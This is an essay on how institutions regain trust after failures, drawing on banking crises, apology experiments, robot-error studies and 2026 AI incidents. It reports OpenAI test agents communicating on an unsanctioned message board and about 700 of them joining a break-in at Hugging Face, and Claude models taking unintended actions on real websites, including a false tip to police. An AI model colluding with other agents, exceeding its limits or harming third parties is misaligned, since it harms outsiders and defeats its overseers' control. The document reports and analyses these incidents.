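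The July incident fits both descriptions. OpenAI had chosen to switch off some safeguards for the test, and a more cautious rival could point to that decision. Its models had also unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another, and people might reasonably wonder whether other companies' models would do the same. OpenAI's leading position makes things worse for its rivals, because many people think of ChatGPT when they think of AI. Longoni and colleagues cite marketing research in which a scandal was more likely to spread to competitors if the company at fault was typical of its industry, or if the scandal concerned something typical of the industry's products.

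Rivals therefore have an interest in the details. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the competing company Thinking Machines, called on OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript of the event, Forlini reported. He wanted to know whether the AI agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified its actions. If the cause was a lapse specific to OpenAI, a competitor can show customers that it works differently, preferably with outside confirmation. But a competitor that presents itself as the safe choice takes a risk if the cause lies in how all such models behave, because its own models may fail next.

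## What failed institutions do to regain trust, and what works

After a firm fails, its rivals can point out how they differ from it, but the firm itself has to attempt trust repair, which means acting to regain people's trust. Its first decision is usually whether to apologise. Experiments suggest that the right choice depends on whether people blame the failure on incompetence or dishonesty.

### When an apology helps

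In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a woman interviewing for a job as a senior tax accountant. The recruiter mentions that people at her last firm accuse her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version they say she did not know the tax rules well enough (a competence failure), and in the other they say she did it on purpose (an integrity failure). She then either accepts responsibility, apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

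The students played a manager deciding whether to hire her and rated her on 7-point scales. When she was accused of ignorance, they rated her integrity at 5.32 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. When she was accused of dishonesty, the denial earned the higher rating, 4.39 compared with 2.73 for an apology. A second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo with the finding of an official investigation, which had either confirmed the accusation or cleared her. The table gives the average likelihood of hiring her in both experiments.

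| Accusation | Her response | Nothing proved (first experiment) | Found guilty (second experiment) | Found innocent (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge | Apology | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Poor knowledge | Denial | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by what people infer from a single act. Most people accept that a skilled accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so admitting one does little harm to her reputation and makes her promise to improve believable. But they also think that honest people do not cheat, so a single admitted fraud convinces them that she is dishonest. Good behaviour afterwards does little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

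After an accusation of dishonesty, an apology worked less well than a denial but was probably better than no response. In a pilot study, 38 other students rated the likelihood of hiring the applicant at 4.84 just before they heard the accusation and 2.00 just after. In the main experiment, the rating was 3.57 after she apologised. Even a denial did not bring it back to its level before the accusation.

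Whether denial helps depends on what investigators find. A dishonest job applicant gained 0.88 points by denying if nobody proved the dishonesty, and lost 1.25 points if somebody did. By these figures, an applicant who cared only about getting the job would do better to deny if the chance of exposure seemed to be below about 41%. This threshold is rough because it combines two experiments with different students, but a company whose failure attracts regulators, journalists and lawsuits probably faces a higher chance of exposure than that.

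Once the investigation had proved the applicant's dishonesty, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had falsely denied it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). Kim and colleagues worry that this gives guilty people a reason to lie. A false denial that succeeds also leaves people trusting someone more than she deserves.

Fuoli et al. write that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that denial works better than an apology after integrity failures. They found the same for an organisation, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, had more mixed results. An organisation's apology won trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologise, but a drawback made it less successful than either. The net effect may therefore depend on how far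 people already hold the organisation responsible. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi add that apologies seem more sincere if they mention changes in procedure, which suggests that an apology works better when the organisation also acts.

### Four stages for an organisation

Unlike a job applicant, an organisation can try to regain trust by replacing its managers or inviting inspectors in. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, by Gillespie and Dietz, proposes four stages, in order: immediate response, diagnosis, reform and evaluation. The paper is about how employers regain the trust of their own staff. Much of its reasoning also applies to the public, although the public knows far less about what happens inside an organisation.

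In the immediate response, which Reuters Events puts in the first 24 to 72 hours, leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret for its consequences, promise a full investigation and stop anything that is still dangerous. Gillespie and Dietz advise against explaining the causes this early, because the explanation may prove wrong. After the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, early accounts blamed individual workers, but the official investigation found poor training, inadequate maintenance and unclear responsibilities. Silence is also risky. Exxon's "no comment" after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill alienated its employees, the press and the affected communities.

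The diagnosis should cover the whole organisation, including the parts that failed to prevent the problem. Gillespie and Dietz expect trust to fall if the diagnosis is either rushed or slow. They recommend publishing an honest diagnosis even though it may lower trust for a while, especially if it reveals dishonesty, because people who learn that a company has withheld its findings will assume it has something to hide.

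Once the organisation knows what went wrong, it begins reform with an apology and any compensation. It then adopts controls, such as monitoring and penalties, to make a repeat harder, and demonstrates skill, care or honesty to give people a reason to trust it again. Gillespie and Dietz expect demonstrations to work better after a competence failure and controls to work better after an integrity failure, because honesty is easy to fake. They also expect people to give an organisation more credit for controls it adopts voluntarily than for those a government imposes. In the last stage, evaluation, the organisation checks whether the reforms worked and corrects them.

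Gillespie and Dietz rule out denial altogether, but they consider only failures for which the organisation is at least partly responsible. The applicant in Kim and colleagues' video might have been innocent, so the two papers don't necessarily contradict each other.

These stages are proposals supported by reasoning and examples, and researchers have tested few of them directly. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions*, a review by Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), identifies six ways of restoring trust and concludes that an organisation cannot rely on any one of them alone. In *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey followed a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. Managers had to combine investigations, explanations, apologies, penance and reforms. A single case can show how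 these steps fit together, but not which of them restored trust.

### Words and deeds in banking

Banks and governments have tried most of these remedies since 2008, so the banking record is imperfect evidence of whether actions restore trust.

**Compensation** has the best support from experiments. Gillespie and Dietz cite research in which offers of penance restored cooperation better than words alone. But in banking, giving people their money back seems mainly to prevent further damage. Although the sound Indian bank paid everyone who withdrew money in the 2001 run, few of them had restored their balances six months later. Confidence collapsed in Cyprus after the bailout imposed a levy on deposits, but it also collapsed in Spain, which had no levy.

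British banks repaid customers about £38 billion for payment protection insurance that the banks should not have sold. They began paying on that scale only after losing a court case against the regulator, so customers had little reason to see the money as a sign of remorse.

The value of bank stress tests as a diagnosis depends on whether supervisors will publish bad results. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve named ten of the 19 largest American banks as needing more capital, about $75 billion in total. That probably helped investors, who read such reports, but there is no sign that it won over the general public. Americans' confidence in banks was at its lowest three years later. A test that misses the problem may do harm. In July 2010 European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks, and by the end of November the country had agreed to an international bailout. The Belgian bank Dexia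 passed the next year's test in July and needed rescuing in October. Belgians' confidence in their banks then fell, although the collapse alone could explain that.

Rules requiring banks to hold more capital probably do more than the other remedies to make banks deserve trust, but few customers notice them. Economists have not yet shown that these rules restored trust, whereas deposit insurance did steady it in Austria. Customers can easily understand a promise to repay them, but most don't know what a capital ratio means. Governments also imposed the rules on every bank, so customers learn little about their own bank's honesty from its compliance.

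An effect of prosecutions is even harder to find. Gillespie and Dietz cite an experiment in which punishing the wrongdoer raised trust, and many people were angry that so few bankers went to prison. In 2018, Ireland jailed David Drumm, the former chief executive of Anglo Irish Bank, and Spain jailed Rodrigo Rato, the former chairman of Bankia. Confidence in banks has since recovered in Ireland but not in Spain, nor in the United States, where almost no senior bankers went to jail over the crisis. Three countries are too few to settle the question, but if prosecutions had a large effect on trust, Spain should have recovered better than the United States.

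### Repair after errors by robots and AI

Machines that talk can also apologise or explain themselves, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused the player's call for help because it was evacuating somebody else, which the player could not see. The robot told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases it came to help 30 seconds later.

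Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game. It fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with the explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 without it, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it.

The explanation's advantage is less convincing on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Average trust fell by almost the same amount with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). Webb and colleagues stress that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two falls differed. The result is promising but tentative, since each group had 19 people.

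In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that made deliberate errors. Sometimes the robot ignored its error, and sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it. Other times it named the error, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, tried to correct the mistake.

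Both the vague and the precise apology raised trust after the robot put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Neither made a clear difference after the robot froze for 15 seconds, perhaps because it then carried on normally. The vague apology did about as well as the precise one, even though it left the repair to the human. Admitting an error therefore seems to raise trust by itself, at least when the error is obvious and the stakes are low.

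Promises are riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. A broken promise probably makes what looked like a competence failure seem closer to an integrity failure. In other work they cite, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

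An AI company facing an angry public is in a different position from these robots. People in the experiments saw the robot working properly again within minutes, and their trust could recover as they watched. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may regain trust in the product the same way, but she never sees whether the company's security has improved. She learns about that from the news, which rarely covers good security.

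Public attention also differs from attention in the laboratory, where every participant noticed both the error and the response. After a corporate failure, many people hear about the disaster but miss the apology, while others learn of the failure only because the company apologised. If few people have heard of an incident, a detailed confession could lower public trust, even though publishing it is right.

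Gillespie and Dietz point out a further difficulty for organisations. When only two parties are involved, the one at fault usually knows what happened and speaks for itself. In an organisation, many people share the blame, and outsiders hear possibly conflicting accounts from executives, staff, regulators and journalists. Companies also have more obvious motives than robots. People may accept that a machine made a mistake but suspect that managers took a risk for profit, so they can see the same event as a failure of competence by the machine and a failure of integrity by the company.

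### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies do not usually respond with denial, despite the laboratory advice to do so. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each entry, and used a language model to classify the responses the articles reported. In 29% of entries, the model found no response or no real AI incident. The figures below cover the other 6,893 entries and give each response's lowest and highest share across the three databases.

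| Response reported | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Outsiders therefore acted about as often as anyone investigated what went wrong, if not more often. The figures probably understate denial and avoidance, because journalists seldom have anything to report when a company stays silent. They may also understate reform, because the article used for each entry was generally the first one listed, and reforms come later. Popchanovska and colleagues did not count apologies separately, and they recorded what companies reportedly did, not whether it restored trust.

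OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident fits the first two of Gillespie and Dietz's stages, with some delay. Whether its 22 July admission was slow depends on when the company worked out what had happened. The second disclosure, a week later, made the first look incomplete, but if OpenAI had waited for the full technical report in August, the public would have had no account for another five weeks.

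Such responses are informative only if a careless company would probably not have made them. The July admission is not very informative, because Hugging Face already knew about the breach and had good reason to trace it. The August report was riskier for OpenAI, because rivals, regulators and anyone thinking of suing could use its detailed list of failures, although OpenAI chose what to include.

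An outside investigation is harder for an institution to control. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them more believable than findings that cleared the company would have been. They are probably the strongest evidence the public has about the incident, although an investigator can judge only the evidence it sees.

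The value of that evidence came into question in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

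Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If OpenAI's is, the dismissals were ordinary enforcement of the kind of control Gillespie and Dietz recommend. If the researchers' account is right, the company punished people for helping the outside scrutiny that made its disclosures credible. The dismissals could reduce trust in either case, because other staff may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator. Gillespie and Dietz argue that one contradictory signal can undo several good ones, because people watch for bad signs after a failure.

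*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension slows the company's own work, so it is better evidence of concern than the company's wording. The disclosure also came late for at least one victim, the Philadelphia police. A Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police site in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

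At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Gillespie and Dietz expect voluntary restrictions to earn the most credit. But readers who remember the October report may suspect that it was connected to the delay.

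The delay probably sets Anthropic back more than the other responses, because its rivals can keep training while it waits. Its effect on risk looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A response can therefore be good evidence of a company's intentions without making anyone much safer.

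Outsiders also struggle to check a training delay, because they cannot see when a run would otherwise have started, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The pause on releases is easier to check because customers would notice a new model, but Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough to end it. An outside body with access to the test results could make that decision more believable, much as METR's numbers did for the July incident.

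## When less trust means better decisions about relying on AI

An AI company gains when people trust it again, but the public gains only if the company deserves that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that more trust is the wrong aim. She wants people to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, and cites Bernie Madoff's clients as an example of too much trust. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that trust benefits the people who give it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can benefit someone who is duping them.

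A chatbot user's trust is well placed when their reliance is calibrated, meaning they rely on the system as much as its actual reliability and the stakes justify. Losing trust after an incident helps people who had relied on AI too much and harms people who had not.

### When to check an answer

A simple rule covers many everyday cases. It makes sense to accept an AI answer without checking it if:

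error rate × loss from a wrong answer < cost of checking

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether she can deduct an expense from her taxes. A wrong answer would cost her $200, and looking up the rule would take a few minutes, which she values at $3. If the chatbot gets 2% of such questions wrong, accepting an answer costs her $4 on average (0.02 × $200), so she should look up the rule. If it gets 1% wrong, the average loss is $2 and she should accept the answer. The break-even error rate is 1.5% ($3 ÷ $200).

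Now suppose the true rate is 1%, but news of an AI incident convinces her that it is 10%. She expects to lose $20 per unchecked answer, so she checks them all. The table shows the costs of this mistake and the opposite one over 1,000 questions.

| True error rate | Rate she believes | What she does | Cost of checking | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Accepts every answer | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
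| 1% | 10% | Checks every answer | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 10% | 10% | Checks every answer | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 10% | 1% | Accepts every answer | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Too little trust wastes less than too much here ($1,000 compared with $17,000) only because checking is cheap. If each check cost $15, too little trust would waste $13,000 and too much would waste $5,000. She might also give up on the chatbot. If each answer saves her $10 of work and the average loss is $2, giving it up would cost her $8,000 over the 1,000 questions.

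Less trust therefore improves her decision only if the true error rate is above the break-even rate and she had thought it was below. The break-even rate depends on the stakes. If a mistake in a holiday plan costs $10, a $3 check is worth it only if the chatbot is wrong more than 30% of the time. If a wrong answer about medicine could do $20,000 of harm, the same check is worth it even if the chatbot is wrong once in 6,000 answers. So she should already have been checking the medical answer before any incident, and she can probably still skip checking the holiday plan.

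The rule assumes that a check catches every error. A check that caught only 70% of them would save $2.80 per answer at a 2% error rate, less than the check costs. The rule also assumes that she can absorb the loss. People who couldn't absorb it should start checking at a lower error rate, for the same reason they buy fire insurance.

Rejecting a good answer can also have very different consequences from accepting a bad one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This is a good argument for caution where workers have good training and supervision. Where a worker has little training and no supervisor nearby, rejecting a correct answer could also seriously harm a patient.

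### What an incident is evidence of

This rule uses the error rate for the task at hand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face revealed little about how often ChatGPT gets tax questions wrong, but much more about how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

Suppose someone thinks a company is as likely to be careful as careless, and that a careless company is four times as likely as a careful one to let its test models break into another firm's systems. After such a break-in, she should put the chance that the company is careless at 80%. Suppose she also thinks its chatbot's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, and that the break-in was about as likely at either rate. She should then still consider the two rates about equally likely. Her trust in the company should fall sharply, but her trust in the chatbot's answers should hardly change.

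The incident does matter for some uses of the product. Someone who lets an AI agent send emails or move files relies on it to stay within limits, and OpenAI's models failed to do so. Customers who upload private documents also depend on the company's security. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 British adults in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%). These people could sensibly share less with OpenAI after July and still rely on ChatGPT for recipes.

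People may find it hard to keep these judgments apart. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw disclosures of an AI agent's manipulative tactics. They rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among people who saw no disclosures. Their intention to rely on its advice changed less than their opinion of its character, which suggests that they separated the two to some extent. But by the end, after everyone had learned the agent's real aim, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups, even though one manipulative agent is weak evidence about all the others.

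### Both errors in banking

Deposit insurance stops bank runs by guaranteeing people's money, but it also gives them less reason to watch their bank. An insured depositor loses little if the bank fails, so under the checking rule she is right not to study its accounts. If most depositors reason this way, a reckless bank loses few customers.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more, where institutions were weak and where governments had deregulated interest rates. The study measured crises rather than depositors' behavior, so depositors' carelessness is only a likely explanation. Countries with fragile banks may also have been quicker to introduce insurance.

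Evidence on banks' behaviour fits the same explanation. According to *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013), banks' capital ratios fell by around 15% after their countries introduced deposit insurance, which left the banks closer to insolvency. Large banks and those already heavily in debt did not respond, perhaps because creditors already expected the state to rescue the large ones.

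Like insured depositors, employees have less reason to be careful about relying on AI if their employer bears the losses from their mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Some of the unchecked answers were probably not worth checking, but the number of mistakes suggests that many were.

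Deposit insurance does not always make depositors careless. Martinez Peria and Schmukler's *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?* (2001) found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s withdrew money from risky banks and demanded higher interest from them, and that insurance did not seem to weaken this response. Their working paper on the same countries, *Do depositors punish banks for "bad" behavior?*, found the same response even among small, insured depositors. One way to reconcile this with the evidence from 61 countries is that people may doubt that insurance will pay quickly and in full, and so have a reason to keep watching their banks. The customers of the insolvent Indian bank had good reason for such doubts.

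After a crisis, depositors may punish risky banks more sharply than before. This loss of trust would be useful because it falls on the banks that deserve it. In the 2001 run in India, by contrast, depositors mistakenly withdrew their money from a sound bank. Similarly, it would be useful for customers to leave AI companies with poor safety records, but a general retreat from AI would resemble the Indian run.

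### After people see an AI make mistakes

Much of the research on reliance after errors starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). People in its experiments could use forecasts from a person or a statistical algorithm. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after seeing both make the same mistake, and were reluctant to use it even after seeing it outperform the person. They overcorrected by giving up the better forecasts.

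Several experiments with newer AI systems have found the opposite problem: people react too little. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 reasoning questions. The students then discussed five of them with an AI advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the advisor was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

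| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist the bad advisor. Without feedback, the advisor's record of nothing but errors did not protect them, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The 67% is also worrying, because a good record made students more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

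Trust in the AI began high and fell only with evidence of mistakes. In the first experiment, 61% of students still followed an advisor on a final question they were unsure about, even after feedback had shown them that it was wrong four times in a row. This setting may overstate how gullible people are with ordinary chatbots, which are not instructed to mislead them. But it also gave students clear, immediate feedback, which chatbot users seldom get.

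In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used money to test how people react to AI errors. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five wrong, and then a summary of the results. Participants could bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The last column of the table is the prize multiplied by the success rate participants had seen.

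| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents. Participants relied too little on the good tool and about the right amount on the poor one. Some of this under-reliance may have been sensible, because they had to write the request themselves and may have doubted their skill. Even so, the error rate affected their bids surprisingly little.

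People also seem to revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared participants' estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. For example, if a person first estimates that an AI is 80% accurate and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers, it is as if she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. If the AI then gets an answer wrong, her estimate should fall to 8 out of 11, or 73%. Participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes, which in this example would leave her at 76%.

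That average combines two very different reactions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that participants did not change their estimate after 67% of answers. When participants did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the formula prescribes. Some of the unchanged estimates may be due to rounding, since a person may not bother to change 80 to 81. But if trust in AI works the same way outside the laboratory, a small average fall after an incident could come from a minority who revised their opinion fully and a majority who did not revise it at all.

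In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Participants classified images less accurately while the advice was poor, then returned to their earlier level. The period of poor advice did not make them better at spotting errors, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to.

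Trust also returned in experiments with robots. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people bet money on either a robot or a coin toss, and successful attempts restored their confidence in the robot after a failure. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, users of a wearable robot that helps with gripping let it lead again once it stopped making errors, and their trust returned to its original level.

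Returning to old habits is right if the cause of the errors is gone, as it was in these experiments. Chatbot users usually cannot tell whether the company has fixed a fault or they have stopped noticing it, and an explanation may make this harder. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, took 294 South Korean investors through three rounds of fictional financial advice. One wrong recommendation sharply reduced their trust. A short explanation of the error's cause and the system's limits restored it, with some evidence that trust ended higher than it began. Knowing the limits is useful, but the explanation gave no evidence that the next recommendation would be better, so it is hard to justify trusting the system more than before the error.

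### What helps people calibrate

The general scepticism that an incident could cause seems to do little to improve people's decisions about relying on AI. Peters and Scharlau told half of their participants to stay cautious and judge each piece of advice for themselves. These participants did no better than the rest and gained slightly less from correct advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning lowered trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims on people's reasoning.

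Lowering trust uniformly also tends to replace one error with another. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more correct advice when it was low. Dermatologists showed the same trade-off in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

Scepticism in polls also does not mean that people check what AI tells them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI information only some of the time or hardly ever. Yet *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified what AI produced. The most sceptical people often do not use AI. NORC found that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI information, compared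 with 20% of people who never used it. If news of an incident mainly deepens the doubts of non-users, it will prevent few mistakes.

The feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments worked much better because students found out which answers were wrong. Outside the laboratory, the results of career or dietary advice may take years to appear and have many possible causes. A user could create her own feedback by checking a random sample of answers, but a small sample reveals little about rare errors. If she checks 100 answers and finds no mistakes, the error rate could easily be 1% or 2%, since the chance of that result is 37% at a 1% error rate and 13% at 2%. In the tax example, the difference between a 1% and a 2% error rate determines whether checking is worth the cost. She would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and checking them at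 $3 each would cost $900.

Asking a second AI takes less effort, but it may not be an independent check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Overall, the teams handled the advice well. They missed 3.9% of the chances for AI to correct them, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of the chances to correct it.

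Companies could help by showing how likely each answer is to be right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people's reliance on the AI matched its actual correctness more closely when they could see its confidence, while detailed explanations and questions that prompted reflection had less effect. Showing confidence helps only if the figures are accurate, which users cannot easily check.

Independent testers can check such figures and measure error rates once for everybody. For the checking rule, they would need to publish a separate rate for each kind of task, because an average over tax, travel and medicine could be badly wrong for all three. In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill argues that a good audit can reveal whether someone is trustworthy and so give people reasons to trust them or not, but she also observes that the spread of auditing has generated a lot of mistrust. People also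 have to decide whether to trust the testers, and in a lecture on the University of Cambridge website, O'Neill concludes that there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

Testers who want to help users would also need to report separately on how careful a company is and how accurate its product is. METR's investigation of the July incident was useful to anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI with powerful agents, but the shop owner deciding whether to spend $3 on checking a tax answer would need a test of tax answers.

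## How lost trust becomes political backlash

Political backlash means the votes, laws, lawsuits and protests that follow from lost trust. People who distrust an AI product can check its answers or stop using it, but those who distrust the company that made it, or the officials who supervise that company, can also vote for a party that promises to punish the company or officials, join a protest or support a lawsuit. Financial crises provide the longest record of such backlash, because democracies have held hundreds of elections in the years around bank failures.

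### Votes after financial crises

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, matched the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 with systemic banking crises. Their figures for extreme parties begin in 1919. Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after it, while the far left made no clear gain. The far-right category includes anti-immigration populists as well as fascists, and the populists account for most of the gains since 1950. In Norway, for instance, the Progress Party won 3.7% of the vote in 1985 and 13% in 1989, two years after a banking crisis began.

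Banking crises usually bring recessions, so the economists also compared them with downturns without a banking crisis. The table shows the estimated change in the far-right vote five years after a downturn began, as an approximate percentage of its earlier level.

| Type of downturn | 1919–2014 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | +33 | +36 |
| Ordinary recession | +8 | +9 |
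| Unusually deep recession without a financial crisis | +12 | +29 |

Funke and colleagues estimate that the far right's vote share rises by about 30% after a financial crisis. That would take a party from 6% of the vote to about 8%, a smaller rise than in the raw averages. The contrast with ordinary recessions is strong, but the one with deep recessions is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Over the first four years, the far right clearly gained more after financial crises than after deep recessions, but by the fifth year the difference could be due to chance. For the period since 1950, the deep-recession estimate is 29, but the true figure could be anywhere from about −20 to +78.

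Support for governments differs more clearly between financial crises and other deep recessions. In the post-war data, the governing parties' vote fell by about 9% within two years of the start of a financial-crisis recession, but held steady or rose for a time after other deep recessions. The average number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also rose after financial crises, from about 1.2 a year to just under 3.

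Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a recession caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crisis on bad policy and favouritism. Bailouts are also unpopular, and crises may set debtors against creditors or widen inequality. The first two explanations resemble integrity failures, which would make lost trust the link between the crisis and the vote. But these explanations are conjectures. The study used voting and economic data and did not measure trust.

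The far-right gain is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year, but it may not have vanished. The best estimate is still as high as 20% in the tenth year, down from a peak of 30% to 40%. The extra parties that enter parliament after a crisis last longer, about a decade in the post-war data. Confidence in banks took more than a decade to return in the median hard-hit country after 2008, so the political effects seem to last about as long as the distrust, or slightly less.

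### Lost income or lost trust

A crisis costs people money and also gives them someone to blame, and national figures cannot easily separate the two effects. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, separates them better by comparing German cities. Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931 after the bankruptcy of a textile firm to which it had lent the equivalent of 80% of its own equity. A general banking crisis followed. The paper covers 209 cities and counts nearly half of them as exposed, meaning that Danatbank had a branch there or served an above-average share of local firms, weighted by assets.

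Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by about 17 percentage points in the average city, and by up to 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in comparable ones. Exposure did not predict Nazi votes at any election before the bank failed, which is good evidence that voting in these cities was not already diverging from voting elsewhere. Incomes also fell by 7.8 points more in exposed cities, compared with an average decline of 14.4%.

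Removing the effect of income eliminated at most a tenth of the extra votes, which suggests that poverty does not explain most of them. This result probably understates the role of income, because the government published city incomes only for 1928 and 1934. Neither year is close to the 1932 election, so the adjustment relies on a poor measure of lost income and misses some of its effect.

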